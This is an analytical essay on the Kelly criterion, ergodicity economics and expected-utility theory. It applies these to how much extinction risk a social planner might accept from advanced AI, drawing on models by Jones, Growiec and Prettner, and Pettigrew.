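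Kelly's criterion avoids the circularity because each strategy in an endless game has a growth rate, and these rates can be ranked, but the rest of the objection still applies. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, accepts that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to finish a long sequence with more wealth than a rival, and therefore with more utility. He denies that this makes the strategy best. For every utility function in the γ family except the logarithm, some other strategy has higher expected utility regardless of the number of rounds, and Kelly's strategy never becomes even a good approximation to it.

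It sounds impossible for a strategy to bring more utility almost every time and still have lower expected utility. The 60% coin shows how it happens. Take a bettor with γ = 2, whose utility is 1 − 1/x, where x is wealth as a multiple of the starting bankroll. Each round multiplies the expected value of 1/x by

0.6/(1 + f) + 0.4/(1 − f).

At the Kelly stake of 20%, each round multiplies the expected value of 1/x by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which is exactly 1. Expected utility therefore stays at zero however many rounds are played, so this bettor values Kelly betting exactly as highly as never betting. At a 10% stake the factor is about 0.99, and after 300 rounds expected utility has risen to about 0.95, close to its ceiling of 1.

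Over those 300 rounds, the median Kelly bettor multiplies the bankroll by about 420, and the median bettor staking 10% multiplies it by about 91. For someone with γ = 2, the difference between these fortunes is less than 0.01 in utility. The rare long losing runs outweigh it because they shrink the bankroll far more at the higher stake. A bettor with γ = 0 objects that Kelly stakes too little, because staking everything makes the mean grow faster.

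Samuelson made the point again in 1979, almost entirely in words of one syllable, in a paper reprinted as *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011). He agrees that someone who maximizes the mean log of wealth over N bets will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he would still rather bet according to his own taste for risk.

### What the Kelly side concedes

William Ziemba, a finance professor who wrote about Kelly betting for decades, received three letters from Samuelson on the subject. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) agrees that Kelly's rule maximizes expected utility only for people with log utility. He also agrees that a Kelly bettor can lose heavily no matter how long the game lasts, and illustrates this by simulating 1,000 bettors who each start with a wealth of 1,000 and make 700 bets. Each bet has an expected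 profit of 14 cents on the dollar and a chance of winning between 19% and 57%.

| After 700 favourable bets | Kelly stake | Half the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Lowest wealth in 1,000 runs | 18 | 145 |
| Runs that end no higher than they began | 130 | 46 |
| Runs that end above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The unluckiest Kelly bettor lost more than 98% of the starting money without making a bad bet. Ziemba advises bettors to know this risk in advance and to stake less than the full Kelly amount if they can't tolerate it. Samuelson had suggested in his letters that half Kelly, or a utility function of −1/w (where w is wealth), fits how investors behave better than the logarithm does. That function is the γ = 2 case with a constant left off, so the two men largely agreed on what a sensible investor does.

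Ziemba agrees with a point made by the economist Harry Markowitz. If one portfolio eventually gets ahead of another and stays ahead for ever, it is natural to call it better in the long run, but Markowitz didn't think it followed that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should choose it. Kelly made a similar point in 1956, when he wrote that if play stops after a fixed number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich.

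So the two sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about what it gives people reason to do. The Kelly rule is the right policy for people with log utility. Everyone else can use the mathematics to work out what will very probably happen if they follow the rule, but they still have to decide how much the improbable cases matter.

### Peters and the logarithm without tastes

Ole Peters thinks this settlement gives utility too large a role. He believes, as Kelly did, that the logarithm comes from compounding and not from how much people enjoy money, so someone whose wealth doesn't compound should maximize something else.

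Peters and Adamou work this out in general in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, still under revision in September 2026). They begin with the *wealth dynamics*, a rule for how wealth changes over time. A worker with wages and no savings gains or loses roughly fixed sums, so the dynamics are additive. A person living on investments gains or loses percentages, so the dynamics are multiplicative. Peters and Adamou then look for an *ergodicity transformation*, a function of wealth whose average change per unit of time converges to its expected value. This function is wealth itself for additive dynamics and the logarithm of wealth for multiplicative dynamics. The agent picks the option with the highest expected change in the function. To an observer, the agent looks like an expected-utility maximizer with linear or log utility.

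Wealth can also follow rules between these two. Suppose each win raises the square root of a person's wealth by 1 and each loss lowers it by 1. From $100 the person moves to $121 or $81, and from $10,000 to $10,201 or $9,801. The swings grow with wealth, but more slowly than wealth does. Under this rule, an agent who maximizes growth behaves like someone with square-root utility. Peters and Adamou show that for almost any smooth utility function, there are wealth dynamics under which maximizing growth is the same as maximizing the expected value of that function.

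In his 2011 paper *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters complained that Bernoulli had been happy to accept a square root in place of the logarithm, and took this to show that Bernoulli hadn't understood the role of time. He warned that anyone free to choose a utility function can use it to justify reckless behaviour. Under the general theory, however, there is nothing inherently wrong with a square root. The logarithm is justified only if the gamble is actually multiplicative, which requires evidence in each case.

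The case for maximizing growth rests on a criterion much like Kelly's. The agent prefers one process to another if the probability that the first leaves more wealth approaches one over time. Peters and Adamou describe this as preferring more to less in situations where time removes the uncertainty. They contrast it with orthodox economics by claiming, provocatively, that people who maximize expected utility don't maximize utility. Someone with linear utility accepts the +50%/−40% coin flip every time, and their utility dwindles with probability approaching one.

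### The economists reply

In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (*Nature Physics*, 2019), Peters accused economists of assuming ergodicity without noticing. Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied in the same journal, in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes and makes no assumption about time. A patient who chooses once between operations with 95% and 90% survival rates, for example, isn't averaging over repeated operations or over copies of themselves in other universes. Peters objects that nobody ever receives the expected value. Doctor and colleagues answer that nobody needs to, because the expected value is a way of ranking the options rather than a possible outcome.

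They also give a case in which maximizing the growth rate gives a very bad result. Somebody with $10,000 must go through three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so the person ends with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10^−200,000, practically zero, with probability 0.0001. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves the person with $10 million. But measured in powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 a round and B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19, so maximizing the growth rate means choosing A.

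Over 100,000 rounds B's disaster is nearly certain, so Peters could object that three rounds are not a long run. But everyone who has to choose has only a finite time ahead. Log utility also ranks A above B, for the same arithmetical reason, which is some evidence that it penalizes very small chances of near-total loss too heavily.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares maximizing the growth rate with maximizing expected utility on a standard investment problem. A stock fund has expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe fund pays r. An investor who maximizes the growth rate puts a share (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth in stocks. An investor who maximizes expected utility puts in (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ is their relative risk aversion, so the formulas agree when γ = 1. With an 8% return, 20% volatility and a safe rate of 2%, every investor under the growth rule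 would borrow to hold 150% of their wealth in stocks, while an expected-utility investor with γ = 3 would hold 50%.

Toda then adds wages earned in youth and middle age, retirement in old age, and spending throughout life. Economists have standard methods for this problem, but Toda doubts that growth-rate maximization can solve it, because a person wants to live well in each period, not only to have the most wealth at the end of life. Doctor and colleagues raise the same difficulty.

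The charge of pseudoscience is overdone. Toda bases it on a lack of testable predictions, but he calls the portfolio formula testable. The formula prescribes the same portfolio to everyone in the same market, which can be checked and looks false. Peters and Adamou also defend the theory as falsifiable, because it predicts that the same person will behave as if they had a different utility function when the dynamics change.

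The economists Matthew Ford and John Kay argued that ergodicity economics avoids the main problem of decision theory, because it applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters and Adamou, treat this as a misreading of the theory. Yet Peters and Adamou's criterion compares options after a wait long enough to make the winner nearly certain. Someone who must choose before then still faces the uncertainty that Ford and Kay had in mind.

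Quiggin was less hostile than some other economists. In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, he recognizes an idea he had used himself, that anyone who keeps taking extreme risks with low probabilities will very probably suffer the bad outcome eventually. He sees this as a rationale for *rank-dependent utility*, a theory in which the weight given to an outcome depends partly on its rank among the possible outcomes, so the worst outcomes can get more weight than their probabilities alone would give them.

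### The Copenhagen experiment

A group led by the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme in Copenhagen tested Peters's unusual prediction about changing dynamics. Meder, Rabe and colleagues published the results in 2021 as *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*.

Doctor and colleagues describe the experiment's design, based on an early version of the paper. Every participant began each of two treatments with about $150 and made 312 choices between two gambles, each with two equally likely results. In the additive treatment, the results added or subtracted sums of money. In the multiplicative treatment, they multiplied the participant's money by a factor above or below one. At the end, the experimenters drew 10 of the 312 rounds at random, played them out and paid the final amount, limited to between zero and about $560.

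The participants chose as if they had roughly linear utility in the additive treatment and roughly log utility in the multiplicative one. In each treatment, that is the utility function that makes wealth grow fastest. An ordinary expected-utility model gives each person a single utility function, so it doesn't predict a change between treatments.

Doctor and colleagues think the analysis is wrong. Meder and colleagues treated each choice as if participants received its result immediately, but they received only the final payment. An expected-utility maximizer would have cared about the spread of final payments that all 312 choices produced together. Nobody could have worked that out, and the multiplicative treatment made it even harder because people are bad at judging compound growth. Participants may therefore have chosen more cautiously in that treatment because they couldn't tell the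 odds, without valuing money any differently. The cap on payments further complicates the analysis because it meant that neither treatment was purely additive or multiplicative.

Their alternative explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle whether it is right. They add that a clean refutation of expected utility wouldn't upset economists, who have known of violations for decades and mostly use richer theories to describe behaviour. On Peters's side, the website Ergodicity economics reported a similar but much simpler experiment in Brussels in February 2025, and Peters and Adamou now write that recent experiments show the predicted shift robustly.

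Even a perfect replication would be limited evidence about how to treat a gamble with civilization. It would show that people adjust to compounding when they play for a few hundred dollars, but a laboratory experiment can't establish whether they are right to, or whether the same adjustment suits a choice about everyone's survival.

### From wealth to civilization

Peters and Gell-Mann claim that their argument applies to anything that a random growth process describes well, not only money. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations, have taken this as a way out of the problem Cowen's game poses for them, which is how to count every life equally without destroying the world.

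They argue that Cowen's game is multiplicative, because each round stakes everything that exists and each prize builds on the last. The expected value of such a game is an average over many worlds, but there is only one. If 500 worlds played the 90% version, about one would be left after 59 rounds. On this view, a longtermist can use expected value where gains add up, as when a charity buys bed nets, and long-run growth where a risk repeats and compounds. The longtermist can then refuse Cowen's game because of its structure, without counting anyone's life for less.

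They also apply this to real decisions, such as whether to fund a programme that finds or creates the viruses most likely to cause the next great pandemic, so that vaccines can be ready. Each grant might have a positive expected value, because being prepared could save a huge number of lives. But the chance that a virus eventually escapes from a laboratory grows with each renewal. A funder who looks only at the expected value of the next grant could eventually cause the catastrophe the programme was meant to prevent.

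Critics inside the effective altruism movement replied that this is risk aversion under another name. A person who is risk neutral about lives knows that the 90% game almost always ends in extinction, and plays anyway. Someone who refuses for that reason is not risk neutral, and a curved value function would describe the refusal just as well. The virus example doesn't need ergodicity either, since a funder can add up the risk of the whole series of grants and include it in an ordinary expected value calculation.

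Their most damaging objection is that any finite series of bets can be rewritten as a single bet, and the longtermist's rule can lead to a different choice for each version. Two flips of the +50%/−40% coin have the same possible results and probabilities as one gamble with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. Someone following the rule judges the two flips by growth and rejects them, but judges the single gamble by expected value, a gain of about 10%, and accepts it. The rule would likewise require refusing ten rounds of Cowen's game but accepting the same ten rounds offered as one gamble.

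A defender can answer that the choice should depend on whether more gambles will follow, not on how they are packaged. That is a better rule, but it makes the decision about today's gamble depend on what gambles may arise next century, which is hard to know.

The rule also makes it hard to compare its two kinds of case. A donor choosing between bed nets and pandemic prevention would have to weigh lives saved per year against a percentage rate of growth. Under Peters and Adamou's criterion, the donor would pick whichever option leaves more after a long enough wait. That would always be pandemic prevention, because anything that compounds, however slowly, eventually overtakes anything that only adds up.

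Toda's retirement problem illustrates another mismatch between the growth criterion and utilitarianism. The criterion depends on where a process ends up, while utilitarians count all the well-being along the way. They would greatly value a civilization that flourished for a million years and then died out, even though its long-run growth rate would be no better than that of one that died out after a week.

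The growth view fits climate damage much better than it fits extinction. In August 2025, "Time, Space, and Climate Damages", a piece on the Ergodicity economics website, asked whether a problem looks different over time than across an ensemble. To see how it might, suppose an economy's output grows by 3% in nine years out of ten, and in the remaining year storms and failed harvests destroy a quarter of it. Expected output rises by 0.2% a year, so the average over all possible futures is about 22% higher after a century. In a typical future, with ninety good years and ten bad ones, output is about 20% lower.

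Here the losses are partial and recurring, and each year's output builds on the last, so the conditions for Kelly's theorem hold. A planner who looked only at the average would miss that most futures are poorer. An economist who assumes log utility would also notice this, without mentioning ergodicity, and one who assumes γ = 2 would be more concerned still.

### A gamble taken once

Suppose somebody offers Cowen's gamble only once, and everyone knows that nothing like it will come again. Kelly said that to apply his theory, the gambler must be able to reinvest the winnings and vary the size of the stake. Neither is possible here, because there is no second round and the stake is fixed at the whole world. Kelly's theorem relies on the law of large numbers, which needs many rounds, so it doesn't favour playing or refusing.

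Someone facing a single round can still calculate the expected logarithm and refuse the gamble because it is minus infinity, but that is just applying log utility. The argument that the logarithm is more than a matter of taste depended on repetition. Without repetition, the person who refuses needs some other reason to prefer logarithmic utility to linear or square-root utility.

Long-run reasoning is more relevant when a unique gamble belongs to a long series of different gambles. The law of large numbers requires many roughly independent bets, none large enough to swamp the rest, but they need not be identical. Suppose a government has a single chance to adopt a policy that might raise national output by half or cut it by 40%, with equal probability. If its successors will face hundreds of other risks of comparable size, a country that rejects every gamble that lowers the expected logarithm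 of output will almost surely end up richer than one that accepts every gamble that raises expected output. Long-run reasoning also applies when the reason for taking one gamble would justify taking later ones, as when officials accept a gamble with the world that has a 90% chance of success because its expected value is high, and so have no ground for refusing the next.

Maximizing long-run growth doesn't help to rank gambles that could each cause extinction. Any chance of extinction, whether one in a million or 99%, gives an expected logarithm of minus infinity. Turning down every gamble doesn't avoid the problem, because an asteroid or a natural pandemic could still destroy the civilization. Every option therefore gets the same score, and whoever chooses among them must compare the probabilities of extinction directly.

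## The case for curved value: how much extinction risk a utility function accepts

Economists usually judge a gamble by its expected utility, which doesn't depend on a long run of bets and needs no special rule about ruin. If the utility function is curved, great riches justify less risk than they would for a risk-neutral bettor, and the curvature determines how much less.

A utility function's tolerance for extinction risk can be stated as a cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which a hypothetical planner choosing for everyone would still accept the gamble. In one well-known model, the cutoffs for an AI that will either make everyone infinitely rich or kill them all range from 2.6% to more than 90%. They depend on γ, which measures the curvature of the utility function, and on how much better it is to be alive than dead. The second factor gets less attention than γ but can matter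 more.

### Two meanings of log utility

Two people who both claim log utility can disagree completely about a gamble with civilization because they take the logarithm of different quantities.

Someone who treats civilization as the bankroll, and takes utility to be the logarithm of its total size in people or resources, assigns extinction a utility of minus infinity. This person therefore rejects any gamble that increases the risk of extinction, however slightly.

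The other takes the logarithm of *consumption per person*, the amount an average person spends on goods and services in a year. A living person's utility is then a constant plus the logarithm of their consumption. Death is a separate state with a utility of zero, not a very low level of consumption. In an extinction, people lose the value of their lives, which is large but finite, so a big enough gain can make up for a chance of it. Under this version of log utility, a one-in-three risk of extinction can be acceptable.

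The finite version is closer to how people treat their own deaths. They drive to work and take dangerous jobs for higher pay, which nobody would do if death had a utility of minus infinity. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million when they evaluate safety rules.

Adding a constant to a utility function usually changes nothing, because it raises every option equally. Here, though, the utility of death is fixed at zero, so the constant determines how much a person loses by dying, and the modeler needs some basis for choosing it.

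### What doubling everyone's consumption is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones derives the constant from the $10 million figure. He considers a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. Ten million dollars spread over 40 years is $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

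Jones writes this ratio as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility that one more unit of consumption adds. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result as a multiple of what the person already consumes. The utility function is the γ family with a constant ū added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

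If today's American consumption is set to 1, then v = 6 requires ū to be 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Utility today is 6 in all three cases.

Suppose that an AI will either permanently double everyone's consumption or kill everyone at once, and that consumption will stay at today's level if nobody builds it. The planner accepts a probability of extinction p if (1 − p) × u(2) is greater than u(1), so the cutoff is 1 − u(1)/u(2). With γ = 1, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to about 6.69, and the cutoff is about 10%. With γ = 2, utility rises to 6.5, and the cutoff is about 8%. With γ = 3, it rises to 6.375, and the cutoff is about 6%.

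The same calculation works for larger prizes, and for a planner with γ = 0, who values each extra dollar equally:

| Consumption multiplied by | Cutoff, γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 60% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| infinity | 100% | 100% | 14% | 8% |

Curvature makes surprisingly little difference to the risk a planner accepts for a doubling of consumption. Even the planner with γ = 0 refuses a risk above 14%, whereas the risk-neutral player of Cowen's game accepts any risk below 50%. The thresholds differ because a second Earth doubles the number of lives, while doubling consumption only improves existing lives, which already have most of their value.

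When the prize is enormous, the extinction risk a utility function accepts depends almost entirely on its curvature, γ. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, only one-sixth above its current level of 6, so no amount of money justifies more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize justifies any risk short of certain extinction.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

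In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year for ever. With T years of use, the planner's expected utility is proportional to

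e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is the utility of a survivor. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c) in expected lives and adds g × c × u′(c) in growth. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ.

The size of the population and the planner's discount rate don't affect the acceptable risk, because each scales gains and losses equally. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more in terms of consumption, and eventually it is too valuable to risk for further growth.

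With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten. Under log utility, v is 6 + ln c, so ln c has to rise by 4. That requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of about 4%.

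| γ | Best running time | Consumption multiplied by | Risk at the best stopping point | Risk at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% | about 61% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% | about 9.5% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% | about 5% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. At the best stopping point, another year of AI use would do more harm than good, but the use so far has been well worth its risk. At the break-even point, the planner has used AI for so long that the whole venture is no better than never having started. A planner with log utility reaches that point after about 95 years, when consumption is 13,000 times today's level and there is a 39% chance that anyone is still alive. This planner would choose a 33% risk of extinction, but would accept up to about 61% if the only alternative were no AI at all.

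If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. With log utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the AI's use from 40 years to none. Jones says that both risk figures are made up and that the real uncertainty surely covers both.

Under log utility, the planner accepts a higher total risk of extinction as the AI gets safer, because each improvement in safety leads the planner to run it for much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of about 50%. The total rises toward 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero. With γ = 2, the chosen total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

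The model also assumes that the economy grows only while the AI is running, which favours running it. In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years of use. The best running time falls, in one case from 37 years to 15, because people still get richer after they turn the AI off.

Houlden also considers waiting six months to make the AI safer before using it. The AI offers 30% growth, and the wait lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Waiting improves the outcome only if utility is gently curved and either the planner is patient or the wait achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the gain in safety.

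### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model makes the risk a single event. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Adopting AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth, to 10% a year in one version and to infinite consumption in another. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone who is ever alive, and the cutoff is

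δ* = 1 − (total utility without AI) / (total utility with successful AI).

Some versions also suppose that the AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

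With γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption was 14% when consumption would otherwise stay constant forever. In this model the cutoff is half that, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. After discounting, that growth provides half of the utility that infinite wealth could add.

Once γ is 2 or more, raising growth from 10% a year to infinity barely changes how much extinction risk the planner will accept. With γ at 1 or below, the planner will take any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this second result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. His distaste is reasonable, but it means that γ is chosen partly for the conclusion it produces.

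Measurements of people's behavior offer some independent support. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured γ at about 1.5, and the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also prefer that value. But in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they warn that it isn't obvious why the number that describes how individuals spread their spending over time should also apply to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They add that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the decision, and that these people's careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk.

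Longer lives raise the cutoff far more than higher consumption does. Jones's planner discounts the future at an effective rate of 2% a year, half of which comes from deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the effective rate to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. For that gain alone, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 25%, since 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Higher consumption adds only a few percentage points when γ is 2 or 3.

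Jones explains that a death avoided and a death caused are "in the same units", while extra consumption has to be converted into utility by the curved function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a separate case for AI based on life expectancy alone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, distinguishes individual death from extinction because having children partly offsets people's own mortality but doesn't protect against extinction.

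A more patient planner can accept either more or less extinction risk, depending on how much AI reduces deaths. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the effective discount rate without AI from 2% to 0.55% reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce deaths, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because halving deaths then lowers the effective rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the same yearly utility worth eleven times as much.

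A cautious planner can have a cutoff as high as 91% because the curve applies only to each person's consumption. Lives still add up one for one, and in this model a lower death rate with a fixed birth rate makes the population grow faster for ever. Jones gives a simpler case with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of their lives. The planner then accepts up to a 50% chance of extinction, as a risk-neutral bettor would for a second Earth. A planner can therefore be very cautious about consumption and still share Bankman-Fried's risk-neutral attitude to the number of life-years.

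### Paying to reduce the risk

The cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk are calculated as if the technology's danger were fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer.

He starts by assuming that preventing one death is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

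The best amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In the main version of the model, AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. If only the lives of people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of output a year.

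Jones had no data on how well safety spending works, so he ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The initial risk ranged from zero to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed ranged from none to all, and the effectiveness of spending ranged from nothing to almost complete. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

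Jones drew the unknown numbers evenly from ranges he picked, so the 8.1% average depends on those ranges. His case for spending a modest amount is much stronger. In slides from August 2025, he calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of output, or about $100 billion. The argument over γ matters less here than it did for the cutoffs, because the planner only has to compare moderate spending now with an ordinary price for avoiding death, and doesn't have to value a 55-fold rise in consumption.

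Growiec and Prettner get far larger numbers. They consider an AI that automates all human work, takes over the main decisions and makes the economy grow by 30% a year if it goes well. With log utility and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption for ever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But at that growth rate consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it for ever amounts to reaching each level of consumption about seven years later.

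### Where to put zero

Growiec and Prettner find that whether to build this AI at all depends heavily on γ. If the economy would otherwise grow by 1.75% a year, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% for γ = 1, 0.28% for γ = 1.5, and about one in 87,000 for γ = 2.

They also consider the case where building the AI is certain to lead to extinction. With γ = 1.5, the planner would build it only if extinction came at least 196 years later. With log utility, 42 years would be enough.

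The cutoffs are hard to reconcile with Jones's. His planner accepts a 4.9% risk for 10% growth when γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner's planner refuses any risk above 0.28%, even though it has a lower γ and gets 30% growth, both of which should make the gamble more attractive.

Most of the difference comes from which level of consumption is assigned zero utility. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to the utility of living at a minimum level of consumption, which they count as 1. Their published cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, today's consumption already gives people 99.5% of the highest possible utility. Infinite wealth could add only half a percent, so it can't justify even a 0.5% risk of death.

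The same choice makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If the planner keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years' consumption, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16% for γ = 1.5, and from one in 87,000 to about 8% for γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, and they vary growth, discount rates and curvature widely. But they don't vary how much better life today is than death, which changes the cutoff more than fiftyfold.

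Jones's calibration is better anchored, but only for Americans. His utility function reaches zero at one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, with γ = 2, and at about $11,000 with γ = 3. Billions of people consume less than these amounts. Taken literally, the function implies that they would be better off dead, and very few of them would agree.

Jones observes that people in poor countries would accept larger gambles for higher living standards than rich people would. A planner who applies his simple formula to the whole world using the American value of life is therefore more cautious than many of the world's poor would be. That caution may be the right policy, though the formula gives a higher acceptable risk for these people when it uses their own value of life.

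Applying the Kelly rule to the number of people runs into a similar difficulty. harsimony shows that if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who counts every life equally accepts a 52% risk of extinction. harsimony then replaces population with its logarithm to make the planner more careful, on the grounds that the Kelly rule avoids ruin, but the accepted risk falls only to 36%.

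A true Kelly bettor would accept no risk of extinction. harsimony's planner accepts some because the model gives extinction a value of zero instead of minus infinity. The model also counts today's population as one unit, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so at the start a populated world scores the same as an empty one. The choice of unit affects how much risk the planner accepts only because extinction has a fixed value. Suppose the discount rate is 3% and consumption per person doesn't change. Doubling population growth from 1% to 2% then justifies a 50% risk of extinction if today's population counts as one, but only about a 1.4% risk if it counts as eight billion.

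*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) gives extinction a utility of zero and adds no constant to the utility of living people. With γ above 1, every living person then has negative utility, however rich they are, so extinction is the best outcome in the model. The paper uses the model to show that households who can't buy shares in AI companies might veto AI even when it would make society as a whole richer. The choice is conservative for this purpose, as the paper says, because treating extinction as an improvement makes a veto harder to justify. But it also means a higher risk of extinction weakens the households' reason for a veto, so the model can't be used to decide how much extinction risk to accept.

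### Outcomes worse than extinction

Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, assume in their calculations that extinction is the worst possible outcome. If some futures are worse than extinction, a cautious planner has to avoid those too.

Suppose, in the calculation with γ = 2, that a failed AI leaves people in misery instead of killing them, with utility as far below zero as today's is above it. The highest acceptable risk, even for infinite wealth, then falls from 14% to about 8%. If the misery is ten times as bad, it falls to about 1.5%.

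The philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that such futures can turn risk aversion against survival itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, measures the value of a future by the happiness in it minus the suffering, with non-existence at zero. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life. He considers four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability |
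|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. A donor who maximizes expected value would easily prefer the Happy Future Fund, whose expected gain is equivalent to about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life.

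Pettigrew doesn't dispute these values. He argues that a utilitarian who knows which outcomes are best must still decide how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that can give bad outcomes extra weight and is related to the rank-dependent utility that Quiggin favours.

The weight of an outcome is the probability of getting at least that much value, raised to a power k, minus the probability of getting more, raised to the same power. With k = 1, the weights are ordinary probabilities. With k = 1.5, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally would accept 35 species for certain over an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew regards that as moderate risk aversion.

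At k = 1.5, the weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely, but it now has almost five times the weight. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, so by this measure it does more harm than good, and the donor should choose the Quiet End Foundation.

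Here the risk aversion is in how the donor chooses, and value is linear in happiness. A curved value function that extended below zero would push in the same direction, because a large amount of suffering would count for more than an equal amount of happiness.

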